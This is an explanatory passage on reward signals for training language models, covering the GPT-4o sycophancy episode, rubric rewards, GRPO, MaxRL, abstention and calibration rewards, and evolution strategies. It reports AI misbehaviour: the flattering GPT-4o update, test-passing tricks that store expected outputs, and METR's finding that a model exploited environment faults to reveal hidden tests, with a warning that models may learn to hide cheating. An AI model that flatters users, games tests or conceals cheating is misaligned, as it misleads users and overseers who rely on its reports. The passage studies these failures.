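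Even a reward that combines several sources of human approval can go wrong. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

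OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combined several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also believes that user feedback probably made the flattery worse, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

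Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 0.8. In a weighted average, the candid answer scores higher as long as the thumbs signal has less than 40% of the weight. Above 40%, training favours the flattering answer, even though neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive trial and released the update. Such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in their measures, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by the same signal it had used in training.

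*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who presses thumbs-up after a pleasant answer does not yet know whether the advice was good. The role of the thumbs signal is plausible but unproven, because OpenAI called its later account an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time.

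OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model first. These changes improve the checks on a finished model, but they don't determine how much weight each reward signal should have.

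### Judges that reason, and written rubrics

Many reward models output only a number, which makes it hard to see why one answer scored higher than another. A *generative reward model* writes out an assessment before it gives its verdict. It can check a calculation step by step, and a person can read its reasons. However, each score takes more computation, and the stated reasons may not be what determined the verdict.

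There is little reason to expect reasoning alone to stop over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the problem as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. It also cites a proof that, under best-of-$n$ and a broad class of related methods, performance must first improve and then decline. A direct test would repeat the gold-model experiment with two proxies trained on the same comparisons, only one of which reasons before scoring.

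Another approach is to tell the judge what to look for. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each prompt its own list of criteria, each with a weight. In a simple version, the reward is

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. For a question about a medicine, the criteria might be the correct dose (0.5), a warning about alcohol (0.3) and plain language (0.2). Replacing "every" with "each" then costs nothing, while replacing "5 mg" with "50 mg" costs half the reward. BLEU treated these two changes alike. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds that explicit criteria make it easier to interpret what a model is learning from.

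In the same example, an answer with a tenfold overdose that meets the other two criteria scores 0.5, the same as one that gives the correct dose and nothing else. The designer can give no reward unless the dose is correct, but then has to foresee every other error that serious. Rubrics therefore bring back some of the work of specifying a good answer, which comparisons were meant to avoid. A judge can also misapply a well-written criterion.

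*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes attempts to use them both where no automatic check exists and alongside such checks. In mathematics, for example, some researchers use rubrics to penalise solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty steps, which a check of the final answer alone would accept. The survey also cites an experiment that used automatic checks for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either kind of reward alone.

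## Pass or fail: rewards for reasoning and code

When a program can check the result, training needs no reward model. The program compares a final answer with an answer key, or runs code on a set of tests, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This *verifiable reward* is quick to compute and avoids the errors of a learned reward model. But a model that almost never passes gets almost no gradient, and an output can pass the check without doing what the designer wanted.

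### Group-relative policy optimisation

A wrong answer scores 0 whether it is off by one or nonsense, so differentiating the reward with respect to the output gives no useful gradient. As with BLEU, an optimiser can instead use the score-function gradient to raise the expected reward. Here that is the probability $p$ that the model passes, which changes smoothly with the model's parameters.

The best-known way of doing this is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, write that it became a standard method after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used it to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, sets out how GRPO works:

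1. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. The program marks each answer, which gives the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Each answer gets an *advantage* $A_i$, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The optimiser makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It can use the same answers for several updates, so it keeps track of the ratio $\rho$ between each token's new and old probability.

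For each token, the optimiser maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1 - \varepsilon,\, 1 + \varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

where clip keeps $\rho$ between the two limits and $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.2. Once a token in a correct answer has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further brings no gain until the model writes new answers. GRPO also includes a drift penalty like the one in RLHF. *DAPO* leaves it out, on the grounds that a model has to change a great deal to learn long reasoning.

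If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each fail has −0.58. Scoring a fail as −1 instead of 0 leaves the advantages unchanged, because step 3 removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards. The group's mean serves as the baseline, so there is no need for the second network that PPO usually trains to predict the score.

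### When every answer fails

Suppose the model's pass rate on a problem, $p$, is 1%. *ANCORA* (2026) gives the chance of at least one pass in $N$ answers as $1 - (1 - p)^N$, which is about 8% for eight answers. In the other 92% of groups, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the problem contributes no gradient. At a pass rate of 99%, about 92% of groups contain only passes, and these contribute no gradient either.

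More samples would not fully solve this, because the expected reward is itself nearly flat when $p$ is small. In the earlier example with two outputs and one parameter, the slope of $p$ was $p(1 - p)$, which is about 0.001 at a pass rate of 0.001. The slope of $\log p$ was $1 - p$, which is about 1 at the same pass rate. Training on the logarithm of the pass rate would therefore make the gradient a thousand times as large on this problem, but only twice as large at a pass rate of one half.

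### Filtering out groups without a signal

*DAPO* discards uninformative groups. The system keeps drawing problems until it has a full batch in which every group contains both passes and fails. The table shows scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, as the team added successive changes to GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, and averaged each score over 32 attempts at the contest.

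| Training | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 | 38 |
| + penalise very long answers gradually | 41 |
| + give every token in the batch equal weight | 42 |
| + filter out groups without a signal | 50 |

The change in token weights corrects a side effect of GRPO's averaging. GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. Each token in a long wrong answer therefore gets only a weak correction.

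Filtering brought the largest gain, 8 points, but the contest has only 30 questions, so this is between two and three more correct answers. The size of each gain may also depend on the order in which the team made the changes, and the table doesn't show how much results varied between training runs. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that, with groups of eight, filtering held back further improvement after about 75 steps. However, it describes the filter as removing correct answers from within a group, whereas *DAPO* removes whole groups, so the two studies may not have tested the same method.

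*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes the more basic objection that filtering avoids wasted computation but finds no new signal on hard problems, so training concentrates on those of middling difficulty. If 1% of answers to a problem pass, a group of 16 contains no passing answer 85% of the time. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) instead samples answers in stages, stopping once one passes. If none does, it puts an earlier correct answer to the same problem into the group.

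### Success in k attempts

Another fix changes the target to match the number of attempts, as the modified log loss did for Llama-3-8B. The designer maximises *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers passes, which is $1 - (1 - p)^k$ if each passes with probability $p$. The slope of pass@k is the slope of $p$ multiplied by $k(1 - p)^{k-1}$. With $k = 8$, this factor is 7.9 at a pass rate of 0.001 and 0.06 at a pass rate of one half, so training shifts weight from problems the model can already solve to those it rarely solves. But the designer must choose $k$, and training does little to make a model reliable once it is right half the time.

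*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids choosing a single $k$ by training on $\log p$. The logarithm has the series

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1 - p)^k}{k}$$

and $(1 - p)^k$ is the chance that all $k$ answers fail. The gradient of $\log p$ is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half that of pass@2, plus a third that of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary training on the expected reward keeps only the first term.

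The method, MaxRL, needs only a small change to the code. The score-function gradient adds up the gradients of the log probabilities of the correct answers and divides by the number of answers, $N$. MaxRL divides by the number of *correct* answers instead. The paper proves that, on average, this estimate equals the gradient of the first $N$ terms of the series, so sampling more answers reduces noise and brings the objective closer to $\log p$.

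In practice MaxRL also subtracts a baseline, which gives each answer an advantage of $(r_i - \bar{r})/\bar{r}$, where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward. The table compares the advantage of a correct answer in a group of 16 under three rules.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Reward minus mean | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 3.87 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 |
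| 15 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

MaxRL gives the only successful attempt in a group almost four times the weight that GRPO does. GRPO also gives extra weight to very easy problems, where dividing by a small standard deviation makes the advantage four times as large as the difference between the reward and the group's mean.

No rule in the table helps when all 16 answers fail, which happens 98% of the time at a pass rate of 0.001. The average slope under MaxRL is then about 0.016, compared with the slope of 1 that $\log p$ has in theory. Raising the average to 0.6 would take about 1,000 answers per problem.

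### How MaxRL performed

The MaxRL team first tried image classification, where log loss can be computed exactly and used as a benchmark. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely followed training on log loss, while training on the expected reward barely improved from its low starting point. On a million computer-generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat a method based on the expected reward with 128 attempts, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128.

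The team also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using 16 answers per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts in all four tests. With many attempts, it beat both GRPO and the untrained model in 7 of 8 comparisons, and GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to reach the same success rate. Those savings assume a checker that always picks out the correct answer, which is realistic for a formal proof but not for most questions people ask.

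MaxRL can also be slower. When a small model was trained repeatedly on a fixed set of school mathematics problems, rival methods peaked after about 10 passes over the data, and MaxRL overtook them only at about 30. The method requires a yes-or-no reward, and the team has not tested it on answers written by an earlier version of the model. Its large weight on rare successes might also cause problems when the check is unreliable. If the answer key is wrong, or a model reaches the right number by luck, a lone "success" in a group of 16 still gets an advantage of 15.

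### Guessing and saying "I don't know"

Pass/fail scoring also favours guessing over admitting uncertainty, a preference few designers would choose. However unlikely a guess is to be right, its expected score is at least as high as the score for "I don't know". For example, a model that is 10% sure of an answer expects a score of 0.1 if it gives the answer and 0 if it writes "I don't know".

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence because pass-or-fail scoring favours guessing over admitting ignorance. They say some errors are unavoidable in pretraining because certain facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers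 judge their models by benchmarks that discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

They propose to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and to deduct $t/(1 - t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

from answering, which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. For a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) The guess at 10% confidence now has an expected score of −2.6, while an answer at 80% confidence expects 0.2.

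The same scores can serve as a training reward. Suppose a group of eight contains one correct answer, one "I don't know" and six wrong answers. Under pass/fail scoring, GRPO gives "I don't know" an advantage of −0.38, the same as a wrong answer. With the penalty of 3, "I don't know" gets 1.38 and a wrong answer gets −0.57. Awarding 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer would give the same advantages, because GRPO removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

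*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested rewards for abstaining on several models. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. A high reward for abstaining looks risky early in training, because a model that can solve 20% of problems would earn more by always abstaining and would then have no successes to learn from.

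Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much of current models' false output it causes. They concede that three categories are crude, since a wrong dose and a wrong middle name receive the same penalty, and that the ideal penalty would depend on the harm in each application. Penalising wrong answers also makes errors in the answer key more harmful. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a valid answer can fail an exact match because the key omits it. Under the 75% rule, that answer would lose 3 points instead of gaining 1.

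### Adding a Brier term

A model could instead state how sure it is and leave the threshold to the reader. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to give an answer and a confidence $q$, with the reward

$$c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The second term is the Brier score from weather forecasting. For an answer that is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance.

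Not every proper scoring rule would work here. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected reward of $0.5 - 0.693 = -0.193$. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0, which is more than the expected reward for any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct. The Brier term avoids this problem because its penalty cannot exceed 1.

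Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to make some answers uncertain. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. The last two columns give averages over six sets of questions not used in training.

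| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass/fail | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Pass/fail, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Pass/fail plus Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The pass/fail model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what a model with that accuracy would get if it assigned 100% confidence to every answer. Adding the Brier term almost eliminated this error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

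Training with the Brier term has a smaller advantage over using a second model. On mathematics problems the two approaches had the same calibration error, 0.10. The second model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it requires training and running another large network. On unfamiliar questions, the confidence of the model trained with the Brier term was still off by 0.21 on average, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

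The Brier term doesn't discourage guessing either. An answer with a 10% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 10% has an expected reward of 0.01, slightly more than a wrong answer with a confidence of zero. But a reader can see the 10% and ignore the answer.

### Passing without doing the task

A check tests only part of what the designer wants. If a programming task comes with three tests, a program that stores the three expected outputs passes every test without solving the problem, much like the look-up table that has no training error. Training on the test result rewards this program as much as one that does solve the problem. Methods that amplify rare successes would also amplify such a trick, even if it were rare.

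Recent models do find such tricks. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It measured the model's *time horizon*, which is how many hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment to reveal hidden tests or find the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts.

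| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and 270 hours is far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably.

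The evaluation shows that a pass can be a poor measure of ability, but not that pass/fail rewards caused the cheating. METR did not study how OpenAI trained the model, and it believes that the wording of tasks and prompts also affects how often models cheat. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says that this did not change its conclusions.)

Scoring detected cheating as a failure during training too would make the reward depend on detection, so a model could raise its reward by cheating less or by hiding its cheating better. METR commends OpenAI for not training on the model's written reasoning, because doing so could teach a model to conceal its intentions. It also warns that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

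### Optimisers that need only a score

GRPO has to work around the flat reward because it relies on back-propagation. *Evolution strategies* do without it. At each step, the optimiser makes $N$ copies of the model, adds different random noise $\epsilon_i$ to the parameters of each, and scores every copy on a batch of problems. It then moves the parameters towards the noise that did well:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\, \epsilon_i$$

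Here $Z_i$ is the copy's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. On average, the update follows the slope of a smoothed reward, which is the average score of models near the current one. The noise has the same smoothing effect as perturbing a solver's inputs, but it is added to the model's parameters instead of its predictions.

Until recently this seemed impractical for language models, since earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with only a few million parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used 30 copies on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The main test was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, improved from 0.1% accuracy to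 14.4%, while GRPO got it to at most 0.5%. The method may be able to start from such a weak model because each score covers many problems, so the copies' scores can differ even when most problems fail.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for two models in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* and found the opposite. The table gives Countdown accuracy in per cent, with the better of the two GRPO settings Qiu and colleagues tried.

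| Model | Study | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

The studies' results differ most for GRPO, which suggests that Qiu and colleagues had a weak GRPO baseline, although they tuned it separately for each model. GRPO was ahead in seven of eight comparisons across four tasks and two models. Abdi and colleagues describe the gaps as 3 to 4 points, but the gap for Llama on Countdown is 22 points.

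Hoy and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four tasks, and evolution strategies scored 1.5 to 5.2 points higher on each. Neither method, then, has a clear advantage in accuracy on a single task.

Evolution strategies save memory because the optimiser doesn't need to store what back-propagation requires, but each update means running 30 altered models. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reduces the computation by building the noise for each large matrix from two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the thinnest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the copies can share most of their computation. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, cut the number of evaluations per noise direction from two to one. In the same training time, their version did significantly better than the earlier one in 11 of 14 settings,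 with models of up to 14 billion parameters. This comparison did not include GRPO.

The larger drawback of evolution strategies is that they can damage a model's other abilities. Abdi and colleagues found that a model trained on Countdown with evolution strategies kept getting worse at an older test of common sense, even after its Countdown score had stopped rising. The decline eventually reached about 10%, while GRPO caused no such decline. Hoy and colleagues trained models on four tasks in turn. Evolution strategies lowered the score on a test of general knowledge from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it slightly. On a test of following instructions, however, evolution strategies raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3.

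Hoy and colleagues explain the damage as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space don't affect the score, so the update along them is pure noise. After $T$ steps with $d$ parameters, the noise should move the model about $\alpha\sqrt{dT/N}$. With their settings ($\alpha = 0.00075$, $d$ about 4 billion, $N = 30$), this gives 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0, so almost all of the movement was noise. GRPO moved the model by less than 2.

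Evolution strategies might make some exploits harder to learn. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for how short its answers were. Models trained using GRPO with a weak drift penalty or none sometimes answered with a few meaningless symbols, but models trained with evolution strategies did not in any of the runs. The researchers think this is because evolution strategies reward a whole group of models with similar parameters, so a trick that works only for very particular parameters gets little reward. They tested only one task, with four runs per setting. A trick that survived small changes to the parameters would still be rewarded, and so would guessing, because the score still gives nothing for "I don't know".
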